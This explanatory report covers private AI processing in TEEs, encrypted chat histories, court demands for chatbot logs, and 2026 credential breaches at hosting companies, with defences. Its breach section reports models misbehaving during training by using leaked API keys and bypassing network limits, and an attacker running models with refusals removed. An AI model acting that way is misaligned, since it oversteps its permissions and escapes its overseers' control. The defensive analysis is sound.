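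WhatsApp's Incognito Chat with Meta AI, which Meta announced on 13 May 2026, moves the end of the encrypted connection into a TEE. It uses a system that Meta built earlier for summarising messages and suggesting wording. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes the design. Suppose a user asks whether a mole needs a doctor's attention:

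1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that belongs to another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway checks the credential and chooses a TEE, but doesn't see the address.
3. The phone sends the TEE a random number, n. The TEE creates a key pair, pk and sk, and its AMD processor signs an attestation covering n, a hash of pk and the measurements of the software.
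4. The phone checks AMD's signature, n and pk. It also checks that the internet company Cloudflare has signed a log entry for each piece of software in the TEE. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.
5. The phone and the TEE agree on a temporary session key, using pk to prove that the phone has reached the right TEE. The phone encrypts the question with the session key and sends it.
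6. The TEE decrypts the question, gets an answer from a model in another attested TEE, and encrypts the answer with the session key.
7. The phone decrypts the answer.

Once the phone and the TEE have erased the session key, even someone who later steals sk can't decrypt a recording of their traffic. The TEE doesn't keep the conversation, so the phone sends all of it again with each new message.

The relay limits the damage if a TEE is compromised. The memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 worked against AMD's processors, and the flaw in attested TLS affected this system too. But a Meta employee who broke into one TEE couldn't easily route a particular person's questions to it, because Meta chooses the TEE without knowing who is asking.

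Web searches are an exception to the encryption. If the model needs current information, the TEE sends the search terms to Meta unencrypted. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can turn searching off. Each prompt can lead to five searches of up to 100 characters each, so as many as 500 characters per prompt can leave the TEE, enough to include a name and a diagnosis.

This kind of encryption needn't make a chatbot noticeably slower. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a prototype that sends encrypted messages to an Nvidia H100 in its confidential mode. It added less than 1% to the response time for large models and long prompts.

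### Four services

Apple, Meta, Google and the start-up Confer all run AI services designed so that the provider cannot read users' conversations. In each, only the user's device and the protected server are meant to hold the key to a prompt. The services differ more in what outsiders can check than in who is meant to hold the key.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | Confer |
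|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | All the server software, with research tools and access to live servers | The server software, if Meta accepts them as researchers, but not the models or system prompts | At launch, mainly an auditor's report | The attestation and published source code |
| What the service keeps | Nothing after the answer | Nothing after the session | Nothing after the session | Chats encrypted with the user's keys |
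| Outside reviews | Commentary, but no publicly known commissioned audit | Two commissioned audits | One commissioned audit | None publicly known |
| Latest milestone | Expansion to Google's cloud, June 2026 | Full chats with Meta AI, from May 2026 | Launch, November 2025 | Running in November 2026 |

#### Apple

In 2024, Apple announced a service that runs on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user, "not even Apple staff", can see the data, and that no trace of it remains after the service answers. *PCC* (2024), a commentary by the security company Trail of Bits, judged the design far better than many others, but pointed out that Apple could keep its promise to leave no trace only if it never trained models on the data.

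Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the service in June 2026 to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Researchers have broken several TEEs, including Intel's, with cheap equipment, so Apple added other protections. It keeps a public, append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, which should stop an attacker from passing off a server bought elsewhere as one of them. For the most sensitive components, attestation also depends on two independent manufacturers, so a key stolen from one isn't enough to forge it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

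Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It could approve a version that copied prompts, but it has promised to publish every version, so researchers might find the change.

#### WhatsApp

Meta's system has had the most detailed outside scrutiny. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that a 12-week audit before launch found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says these eight could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Christakis and Swire, two law professors, write in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) that Meta fixed all eight before launch. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre launch audit uncovered critical flaws* reports that Meta fixed most of the 28.

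Meta's current design addresses several of the findings:

| What Trail of Bits found | What Meta describes in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| An attacker could reuse an old attestation | The phone sends a new random number and checks for it |
| The attestation didn't have to come from one of Meta's machines | A log lists the machines that Meta has authorised |
| The host computer could insert code into the TEE through tables that describe the hardware | The startup program checks those tables |
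| The system stored models in a format that can run code | The system loads files that contain only weights |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the TEE's software for themselves | Approved researchers can inspect the compiled software and run it in near-production conditions |

The last change only partly addresses the problem, because running a compiled program is no substitute for a reproducible build. Meta also calls Cloudflare's record a "simple log". More advanced logs link their entries mathematically so that anyone can detect a deletion, but with this one outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to delete entries.

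NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a second audit, which examined the feature that summarises messages. According to Christakis and Swire, the auditors spent 115 person-days on it and confirmed from the source code that the service keeps nothing. They also warned that users are anonymous only as long as Meta and the relay company don't combine what they know.

#### Google

Google runs its newest Gemini models for this service on its own AI chips. For the first release, it relied on a design review by an outside auditor, again NCC Group, and promised that independent experts would later be able to verify more. NCC Group's Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) spent 21 person-days on the architecture before examining selected components.

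Google also hides users' IP addresses behind relays that other companies run. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the auditors found a way to identify some users from the timing of traffic through a relay. Google rated the risk low because many people use the system at once, which makes one person's traffic hard to pick out. That argument is weaker when few people are using the system, or when an attacker can watch the same person for weeks.

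#### Confer

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messaging app Signal, runs Confer. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports that Marlinspike says only users can read their Confer chats, and that ChatGPT and Claude don't offer this kind of privacy, although their makers could build it. Confer is much smaller than the other three companies and has less outside evidence for its claims, but unlike Incognito Chat, it lets users keep a chat history.

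### Is this end-to-end encryption?

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the participants' devices have the keys. Christakis and Swire call Meta's system the closest working equivalent for a service that has to compute on a server, but Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* concludes that trusted execution environments (TEEs) can't provide the strict confidentiality that end-to-end encryption promises. dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, calls the foundations shaky against an opponent as powerful as Meta itself and recommends running the AI on the user's own device. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also find on-device AI less worrying.

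Meta acknowledges that its system needs "different security guarantees", and doesn't try to defend against an attacker who works with the chip makers.

Both sides have a point, because a TEE's effect on privacy depends on what it replaces. It gives much more privacy to someone who would otherwise type a medical question into an ordinary chatbot. But two friends whose WhatsApp messages were readable only on their own phones lose some privacy if one of them has an AI summarise the chat on Meta's servers, and the other may not know. WhatsApp has a setting that blocks AI features in a chat, but it is off by default.

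### Keeping a history that only the user can read

Incognito chats disappear when the user closes them, but a service that keeps a chat history has to encrypt it with a key that the user can retrieve later and the provider can't access.

The user's phone could generate a random key to encrypt the conversation history and never send that key to the provider. To add a laptop, the user would scan a code on its screen with the phone, which would then encrypt the key for the laptop. If the user lost the phone before adding another device, nobody could read the history again.

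#### Keys from a passkey

A passkey is a login secret that a device stores and unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. heise's *Confer* reports that Confer derives its users' encryption keys from a passkey and that those keys stay on the device. The usual method is to have the passkey compute a value from an input that the website supplies:

K = F(s, x),

where s is the passkey's secret and x is the input. The website can store x openly, because nobody can calculate K without s.

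Every device with the same passkey computes the same K. Phones often copy passkeys between a user's devices through an Apple or Google account, so a new phone can open the history without help from the chat service. An attacker who takes over that account might also obtain the passkey, though Apple and Google add further checks. If the user deletes the passkey and no other copy exists, the history is lost.

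#### Keys from a password

Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, protects its stored chats with the user's password. Proton's *Lumo security model* describes four layers:

1. Conversation keys encrypt the messages and attachments.
2. A master key, different for each user, encrypts the conversation keys.
3. The user's public key encrypts the master key.
4. The user's password unlocks the matching private key.

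A user needs only the password to read the history on a second device. Proton can't read the history, so it can't restore it for someone who has forgotten the password and has no other recovery method. A service can provide one by also encrypting the master key under a long code that the user prints out, but anyone who finds the printout can use the code too.

Lumo protects a chat less well while the model is answering than it does in storage. The user's device encrypts each prompt with a fresh AES key, then encrypts that key with the Lumo server's public key. Proton's other machines relay the prompt but cannot read it. Proton describes no TEE or attestation, so users have to trust that the server erases the prompt as promised. An intruder on that server could read new prompts as they arrived, but not the stored history.

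The server's key pair is also permanent, unlike the session keys in Meta's system. An attacker who recorded encrypted prompts inside Proton's network, where TLS no longer protects them, could decrypt them all by later stealing the private key.

#### Keys behind a PIN

Some messaging services store the user's private key on their own servers, protected by a short PIN. Cryptography Engineering's *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* describes this arrangement at X and a similar one at Meta's Messenger that uses hardware security modules (HSMs).

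A hardware security module (HSM) matters when a PIN protects the encryption key, because a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values. If the HSM erases the key after ten wrong guesses, a thief who guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of success. If the company storing the protected key can copy it and test guesses on an ordinary computer, it can try every PIN almost instantly. An AI company could protect chat histories with an HSM in the same way, but users would have to trust that the HSM enforces the limit.

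All these methods make a chat history harder to use. The provider can't search text it can't read, so the user's device has to decrypt the chats and build its own index. Support staff can't see a faulty answer unless the user sends it to them.

### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

In 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI no longer had to keep new logs after that September, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

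The newspaper then sought the logs as evidence. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, as Christakis recounts in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). Within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million, with identifying details removed. Almost all the conversations came from people with no connection to the lawsuit. Removing names protects people less when they type their addresses, illnesses or employers into the chat.

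According to Blockworks, Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, reasoned that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to the provider and so had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls are wiretapped.

Encryption at rest doesn't prevent this kind of disclosure, because OpenAI has the keys and the court can order it to use them. Cryptographic erasure doesn't help either, because destroying the key would violate a preservation order.

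A provider that never had readable chats could hand over only ciphertext, and the session keys needed to decrypt it would be gone. The provider also couldn't comply with what Christakis calls a reverse-prompt warrant, a demand to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. Stein's reasoning would be harder to apply, since the user arguably hasn't disclosed anything to a company that can't read the message.

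A court could try to order the provider to change its software to keep copies of future conversations. Leaving aside whether US law allows such an order, Meta or Apple could technically comply, because each controls which software its users' devices accept. But the new version would have to appear in the public log, so the change would be hard to keep secret for long.

Encryption doesn't protect the copy the user keeps. In another US case, investigators searched the home of a defendant named Heppner and seized defence notes that Claude had written for him, Blockworks reports.

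### What the provider can no longer detect

Courts can demand readable logs, but these logs also help providers notice dangerous users, and a company cannot report a conversation to the police if it cannot read it. Christakis describes three cases from 2025 and 2026, two shootings and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, that raised the question of when an AI company should make such a report.

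Law enforcement agencies have made this argument about encrypted messaging for decades. Christakis and Swire expect the agencies to repeat it about chatbots, but consider it weaker than it sounds because investigators can still use location records, device data and many other sources. Those sources may help less before a crime, when a chatbot conversation could be the only record of someone's plans.

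Encryption also changes the company's legal position. Plaintiffs who sue AI companies over suicides and shootings usually argue that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. Close monitoring creates evidence for such claims, so a company may be safer in court if it can't read conversations. Christakis and Swire suggest judging the company instead on how it designed the model's refusals and safety filters.

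### Proposed compromises

#### Filters inside the TEE

A provider can run its safety filters inside the TEE. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta's filters can block an answer there without anyone at Meta learning what the user asked. Meta also hides the amount of traffic between the TEE and the filters, because that amount could reveal the filters' results.

Checking chats inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) works for a single request that is clearly dangerous, such as one for bomb-making instructions. It works badly against a project spread over many chats, because the TEE keeps no record of earlier ones. Anthropic's retention requirement is meant to address this problem. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leave the records with a business customer, whose security team can receive the alerts, but an ordinary person has no such team.

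The provider also loses the examples it would use to improve its filters. If users find a new way past the filters, Meta can learn about it only from its own testing or from a report.

#### Reports from users

WhatsApp users can already report an encrypted message to Meta for review, and Christakis and Swire describe the same option for AI chats. In messaging, a victim of abuse can report the abuser, whereas the only person in an AI chat is the user, who may report a harmful answer but is unlikely to report their own plan to hurt somebody.

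#### Releasing only flagged chats

A provider could program the TEE to release a conversation when a filter detects a serious threat. If people had a billion chats a day and the filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the provider would receive 100,000 innocent private conversations every day. Under Meta's current rules, outsiders could inspect the code that releases chats but not the models, so they might be unable to tell whether a filter looked for planned shootings or for political organising.

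#### Watching the models

Marlinspike objects to scoring everything users write for signs of misuse and passing the worst cases to human reviewers. He proposes monitoring the AI models instead, using small models that each check for one kind of bad behaviour, Constantin reports. This could catch a model that deceives people or encourages self-harm, but not a user who gets harmless-looking help from a well-behaved model and combines the answers into something dangerous.

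#### Legal limits on readable logs

Providers could keep logs they can read, with the law restricting who else can obtain them. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the US government should need a warrant to read chat logs. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that prompts are the "contents" of electronic communications under US privacy law, as courts have found for search queries. FRB Law's *The Surveillance State* proposes that companies encrypt logs preserved under a court order separately, record every access to them and delete them automatically when the case ends.

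These rules would let providers keep detecting abuse, and separate encryption would reduce the number of employees who could read the preserved logs. But the provider would still have the keys, so a thief who took over an authorised account could read the chats. A warrant requirement would also not have stopped The New York Times from obtaining 20 million conversations, because it got them through the ordinary exchange of evidence in a civil case.

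## Break-ins at services that are allowed to decrypt

A company that runs software for its customers has to decrypt their data many times a day without asking them. An intruder who reaches the right systems in that company can request the same decryption without stealing the master key. Three hosting companies reported break-ins in 2026 that put stored customer secrets at risk: Vercel in April, and Railway and Northflank in October. All three store customers' environment variables, which often include API keys for AI services, database passwords and other credentials.

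### From a build server to Railway's KMS

The attacker was inside Railway's systems for 26 hours. The table combines the company's full report, *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), with a Russian summary of it, *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (Antipov, 2026), which gives the hours of the KMS requests.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 06:50 | The attacker starts probing Railway's build servers |
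| 07:28 | The attacker partly escapes a build's isolation, which leads to the theft of a credential |
| 13:58 | An alert about unusual requests to a registry of finished builds reaches an engineer |
| 17:03 | Railway stops all builds |
| 17:28 | Railway replaces the stolen credential and limits which systems build servers can reach |
| 21 October, 04:42 to 07:14 | The attacker sends requests to the KMS |
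| 07:22 | Railway stops builds again |
| 09:24 | Railway finishes removing the attacker |
| 20:19 | Railway cancels every user's session and tokens |
| 20:44 | Railway publishes its first warning to customers |

#### The stolen build credential

A build server turns a customer's source code into a ready-to-run program. At the time, builds for several customers shared one virtual machine, and Railway's software was supposed to keep them apart. The attacker found a previously unknown flaw that let a build read some of the machine's own files. The attacker used those files to get a credential that build servers use to deliver finished builds to other Railway systems.

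Railway had intended the credential only for build work, and the attacker's first attempts to use it elsewhere failed. But Temporal, the software that schedules Railway's build tasks, accepted it as proof of a trusted client. Temporal kept a history of each build, including the environment variables the build used. The attacker read 353 of these histories, according to Antipov, and so obtained some customers' variables without decrypting the main database.

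One history belonged to Railway's own support website, which Railway builds from a repository that also contains the code for many of its internal services. Build servers could fetch saved copies of the code they worked on. The attacker used the credential to copy the whole repository, then set AI agents to search it for weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues describe the attacker's software as similar to ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated attacks, and say it ran models with their usual refusals removed.

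Railway cut off the credential three and a half hours after the first alert and turned builds back on. It didn't yet know that the attacker had a copy of its code.

#### How the attacker got permission to decrypt

TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* explains that the code revealed a badly configured login mechanism, which the attacker used to get temporary cloud credentials. Antipov identifies the mechanism as OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one system confirm a program's identity so that another will give the program short-lived credentials. Companies that use it don't have to store long-lived passwords, but the receiving system needs exact rules about which programs qualify, because a loose rule can let an attacker's program qualify too.

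From there, according to Antipov, the attacker obtained a login credential for a management server, entered the server and found what was needed to decrypt customers' variables. TechRadar reports that the attacker also found credentials for the production database that held the encrypted variables. With both the ciphertext and access to the KMS, the attacker spent two and a half hours requesting decryption, mostly of credentials for AI services. Neither account mentions a stolen master key.

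### How much the attacker took

Cooper and colleagues put the loss at no more than 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, which implies that Railway has roughly 5.4 million. The figure is an upper limit because, as Antipov explains, the logs show the environments for which decryption could have succeeded, but not the exact values the attacker obtained. Railway's preliminary report did not identify those values either, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026).

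Logs with this level of detail would fit the design Railway adopted in 2024, in which one KMS request was enough to decrypt all of an environment's variables. However, Railway may have changed that design in the two and a half years that followed, and other designs could produce similar logs. If Railway was still using the 2024 design, it made the investigation harder, because a complete log under the older system would have had an entry for each variable.

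Thieves used the stolen credentials to run up about $740,000 in charges for AI services. Railway is asking the AI providers for refunds and has promised to cover any charges they won't refund, TechRadar reports. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker meant to sell the credentials for use in distillation, which trains one model to imitate another by training it on large numbers of the other model's answers.

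Evidence of other losses is weaker. Stone (2026) reports in *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets* that the security researcher Taylor Monahan traced thefts of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, from more than 200 addresses, to wallets whose private keys were on Railway. Railway hadn't confirmed the connection. Antipov reports that the attacker's requests also covered credentials for databases and payment systems, but Railway found no evidence that anyone had used them to enter customers' databases.

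### Vercel's readable variables

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, reported unauthorised access to "certain internal Vercel systems" (Vercel, 2026). The attacker got in through Context.ai, a company whose office software could connect to users' Google accounts. Such connections rely on OAuth tokens, which let an app act for a user without knowing the user's password. According to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026), the attacker used stolen tokens for this software.

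Trend Micro (2026) traces the start of the attack to password-stealing malware in February, about two months before Vercel disclosed the attack on 19 April. An earlier version of the analysis described a 22-month intrusion that exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform. Trend Micro corrected both points on 21 April and now says the attacker could read variables only in teams whose access had been directly compromised.

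Within those teams, the damage depended on whether customers had marked their variables as sensitive, a Vercel setting that stops people from viewing a variable's value after it is saved. Someone with the right access could read unmarked variables. According to Borecraft (2026), Vercel notified customers whose unmarked variables the attacker had "enumerated and decrypted", meaning listed and then obtained the values of. VPN Central reports that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive variables.

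### Northflank's warning

Northflank, which also runs software for other developers, disclosed its break-in on 30 October and told customers to assume that all their variables had been decrypted. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists it as the ninth such company to disclose an incident that month. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw that explained all nine incidents, but every public report described attackers searching for stored variables, especially those that gave access to AI services.

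Northflank's warning may have been a precaution, since a company often doesn't know the extent of a theft at first. Railway was in this position on 21 October, when Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, said that the attacker had apparently decrypted some variables but told every customer to replace all of theirs. Railway could give its ceiling of 1.85% only later. Northflank's customers had to act as if all their credentials had leaked anyway, because a credential that might have leaked needs replacing as urgently as one that has.

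By 23 November, suppliers had disclosed another twenty related incidents, according to *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026). *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) describes an attack on the hosting company Zeabur that took a route much like the one at Railway. The attacker began with a flaw in one customer's public service and crossed four internal boundaries to reach the production environment, where they read variables containing API keys.

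### Changes that would have reduced the loss

The published evidence is detailed enough to judge some possible defences at Railway and Vercel. It is much less detailed for Northflank, whose warning doesn't include the attacker's route.

| Change | Railway | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | Supported by the evidence: the attacker relied on a credential and a login rule that both allowed too much | Inference: the benefit depends on what the stolen tokens allowed |
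| A separate decryption service | Inference: it could have kept the management server from decrypting variables | Inference: it could have kept ordinary internal accounts from doing so |
| A key for each customer | Probably little help, because the attacker could use many keys | Probably little help, for the same reason |
| Rate limits on decryption | Inference: a strict limit would have left time to respond | Inference: an intruder with weeks of access could work slowly |
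| Not storing the secret, or making it unreadable | Inference: the attacker could not have taken it from the database | Partly supported: Vercel found no evidence that the attacker read sensitive variables |

#### Narrower credentials

If Temporal had rejected the build credential, the attacker couldn't have used it to read other customers' build histories. Railway already restricted the GitHub tokens that it passed to builds in the same system. They were read-only and each worked for a single repository, so a thief with one token could copy at most one customer's code. A similar restriction on the build credential might have prevented the attacker from getting Railway's own code.

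Narrower build credentials might not have prevented the later decryption, because the attacker tried many routes at once and might have found the faulty OIDC rule by other means. Correcting that rule would have closed the route the attacker took to the KMS. Antipov reports that Railway has since moved builds to separate, temporary virtual machines, so a similar escape should no longer reach a machine running other customers' builds. The credentials on each machine still need narrow permissions.

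The equivalent change at Vercel would have been to limit what an outside app could do with an employee's or customer's account. Trend Micro recommends treating connected apps as carefully as any other supplier. Without knowing exactly what the stolen tokens allowed, we can only guess whether tighter permissions would have stopped this attacker.

#### A separate decryption service

A hosting company could give only one small service permission to use the KMS, and have it release variables in four steps:

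1. A machine that is about to start a customer's program proves its identity to the service and names the environment.
2. The service checks an independent record to confirm that this machine is due to run that environment.
3. The service asks the KMS to unwrap the environment's data key.
4. It decrypts the variables and sends them to that machine alone.

An attacker on a management server would then have no permission to call the KMS, and the decryption service would reject requests that didn't match a planned start. The attacker would have to take over the decryption service or forge a record for each environment. Forging records might be easy for someone who controlled the scheduling system, so the records should come from a system that a build credential can't change.

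This is an inference, because the accounts of the Railway attack don't describe the KMS policy. Railway may already have had a separate service, and the attacker may have found its credential on the management server. In that case, the better remedy would have been to keep the credential off that server.

#### A key for each customer

If each Railway environment had its own data key, the attacker needed more requests but could still ask the KMS to unwrap the keys one after another.

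Separate keys would help more if each machine had permission to use only the keys of the customers whose programs it was running. To decrypt every customer's data, an attacker would then need to take over machines across the whole platform.

Customers could also hold their own master keys, as some ChatGPT and Claude customers do. But during the break-in, the attacker's requests would have come from Railway's systems and looked legitimate. Railway published its warning more than 13 hours after the last known KMS request. Disabling a key then would have protected only variables the attacker hadn't already decrypted.

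#### Rate limits on decryption

If the attacker made one KMS request for each of the 100,000 workspaces, they averaged about 11 requests per second over the two and a half hours. The rate could have been lower, because 100,000 is an upper limit, or higher, because one workspace can contain several environments. Either way, a general quota such as Amazon's default of 10,000 requests per second would have had no effect.

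With a limit of one request per second, the attacker could have unwrapped at most 9,120 keys in the same time. But a hosting company may need to restart thousands of programs quickly after a power cut, and a limit that low would keep them offline for hours. Setting a different limit for each caller makes more sense. Suppose a management server normally decrypts a few variables a day and its limit is 20 requests per hour. An attacker making 11 requests per second would reach that limit in less than two seconds, and reaching it should alert someone immediately.

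Railway also had time to impose an emergency limit on decryption. Almost 15 hours passed between the first alert and the first known KMS request, and its engineers were watching the attacker for much of that time. They could have blocked all decryption except for programs that were starting up, though this might have broken some internal tools. This option is easier to see in hindsight, since Railway believed during the attack that it had closed the attacker's route.

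#### Not storing the secret

When a customer's program starts, it can sometimes prove its identity to the AI or cloud provider through OIDC and receive a credential that might last an hour, instead of reading a permanent one from a variable. An attacker who decrypts the hosting company's whole database therefore finds no AI credential in it. For this reason, Trend Micro recommends eliminating long-lived secrets from hosting platforms.

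The change would also have made any stolen credential harder to sell. Read and McCarthy traced two credentials taken in one of the October break-ins, without saying which one. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft, then made between 14 and 120 small requests a day, apparently to check that they still worked. Heavy use of one credential began four days after the first test, with about 800,000 requests to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. A credential that lasted an hour could have passed the first test but would have expired long before the heavy use began.

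Temporary credentials move the risk to the rules that decide who gets them. The Railway attacker obtained temporary cloud credentials through such a rule. A customer who adopts OIDC therefore has to specify which program may receive a credential.

Some secrets, such as the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet, have to exist somewhere. The customer could keep that key in an HSM that signs payments only up to a daily limit. The program on Railway would then need permission to request a payment but would never receive the key. An attacker who stole that permission could still request payments within the limit.

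Vercel's setting for sensitive variables offers the best evidence for making secrets unreadable, because the same attacker had reached a system that held both sensitive and ordinary variables. But the attacker may have ignored the sensitive ones because so many others were easy to read, and the lack of evidence that anyone read them doesn't prove that nobody did. Customers' programs also need the values, so an attacker who took over the part of Vercel that supplies them could probably get them.

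For Northflank, only one of the five changes, not storing the secret, would have helped whichever route the attacker took. A customer who had stored no long-lived credentials would have had none to replace, even if the attacker decrypted every variable.

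## Leaked, over-shared and unrevoked keys

The attacker who breached Railway had to get through several systems to reach one that could decrypt customers' variables. Many thefts are easier because someone has published the secret or left a copy with a supplier that loses it. 李 (2026) reviews six incidents in *91APP、Zeabur為何接連遭駭* and blames most of the losses on keys that people had put in the wrong place or hadn't replaced.

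Companies call nearly all of these secrets "keys", but the damage and the remedy depend on the type:

| Secret | What a thief can do with it | What stops the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Make requests as its owner | The service that issued it cancels it |
| Signing key | Create new logins or software releases that look genuine | Every program that checks signatures stops accepting the key |
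| Encryption key | Decrypt any matching ciphertext | Nothing, for ciphertext the thief already has |

### Publishing a secret

Developers often share code through public repositories, which keep a history of every change. If a developer publishes a file containing a credential, deleting the credential later removes it only from the latest version.

In October 2026, the independent researcher Ben Zimmermann published a scan of 7.25 million public repositories on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting service. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) describes how two scanning programs searched each repository's full history for credentials and tried each one with the service that had issued it. They found 26,400 distinct credentials that still worked, or about one for every 275 repositories. The largest group was 9,473 credentials for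 Alibaba Cloud, and another 6,007 were for the AI companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenAI. Nearly half of the working credentials dated from 2025, but some were from the late 2000s.

The total is a poor measure of the harm the leaks could do. It includes 3,805 YouTube API keys, which mainly identify a project, although an unrestricted one also works with other Google services. It also includes a credential that gave administrator access to an organisation's account on a major AI platform. Zimmermann didn't say when the month-long scan took place or whether anyone else had used the credentials. He sent lists to the companies that had issued the most credentials but didn't contact the developers. He hadn't confirmed any revocations when he published.

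This method also misses most encryption keys. A scanner can try an API key with the service that issued it, but a symmetric encryption key is a string of random bytes with no service to test it against. The scanner would need matching ciphertext to find out whether the key still protects anything.

In November 2025, Wiz, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, searched GitHub for secrets from companies on Forbes' list of 50 leading private AI companies. It confirmed leaks at 65% of those it examined. The search covered deleted copies of code, build logs and employees' personal repositories as well as the companies' current code. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply. A company that leaked one minor credential counts toward the 65% the same as one that exposed private models, and the list leaves out public companies such as Google.

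AI models can find leaked credentials too. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, covers six reports of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI released in September, which describe models using leaked API keys, uploading data publicly and bypassing network limits. So a leaked credential isn't safe just because no criminal would bother to look for it. Restricting the sites a model can reach during training should help, but only if the model can't bypass the restriction.

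### Giving a secret too much scope

The storage token that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's data opened a whole storage account when visitors needed only a few files. Defang, which deploys customers' software to the cloud, made a similar mistake with an app it used for development and testing. It had connected the app to only two of its own GitHub repositories, but had also let it change deployment environments, the settings that control how code reaches production. Defang (2026) describes how an attacker used the app on 12 November:

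1. Acting as the app, the attacker added code to one of the repositories.
2. The attacker labelled that code as a release.
3. Defang's production environment trusted anything with a release label, so the build system ran the code with access to production credentials.
4. The attacker copied those credentials and used them to download Defang's main database.

Defang confirmed the theft 11 days later. Some of the stolen credentials also worked on customers' GitHub repositories and cloud accounts. If the test app had been limited to reading code and reporting results, the attacker couldn't have used it to add the malicious release.

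Excessive scope also helped the attacker who broke into the hosting company Zeabur in August. According to Lin, Zeabur's older API keys never expired and had no limits on what they could do within their owner's account. The attacker found a batch of them in a cache originally built to match web addresses to services, tested them, and found one that belonged to an administrator. The attacker used that key to read the settings of an internal service, which contained a credential for the root user of Zeabur's AWS account, and logged in as root about three minutes later.

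The root user can do almost anything in an AWS account, including decrypting data with the account's master keys under the default key policy. Zeabur's attacker instead reached customers' data through a credential for the production database, which ran on another company's cloud. A clean-up program in the AWS account had the credential, which gave read access to more than the program needed, including customers' environment variables.

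### Copying a secret to many holders

A shared secret can leak through its least careful holder. OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, also runs a service called Console that stores a team's credentials for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Console calls these providers on the team's behalf, so the members never see the credentials. Fewer people then have copies, but OpenCode becomes another company that could leak them.

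On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed credentials saved by 1.4% of Console's users. In its early announcements, OpenCode didn't say how many users that was, when the access began or whether the intruder had copied anything. Several users reported AI charges they didn't recognise, and one put the loss at $1,700.

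Spending limits in Console couldn't protect these users, because a thief with the credential can call the AI provider directly. Customers have to set a limit with the provider itself. They should also give each tool its own credential, so that they can tell where a leak came from and cancel one credential without interrupting the other tools.

Suppliers often encrypt the credentials they store, but this protects customers only if a thief can't also use the encryption key. PingCAP, which makes the TiDB database, had to consider this risk in October. 蕃新聞's *10月資安事件接連曝光 AI金鑰與軟體供應鏈成攻擊焦點* (2026) reports that an attacker used a compromised GitHub account and leaked credentials to take PingCAP's internal data between 9 September and 7 October. An independent investigation found no sign that the attacker had read customers' databases.

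Heaton (2026) writes in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* that an exported table contained customers' encrypted API keys. The attacker claims that more than 42,000 working keys were readable, but PingCAP hasn't verified this. If the attacker took only the table, strong encryption should keep the API keys safe. To read them, the attacker would also have needed the encryption key, a service willing to decrypt them, or an unencrypted copy from somewhere else. Customers can't check whether the attacker could read their API keys, so they should replace them.

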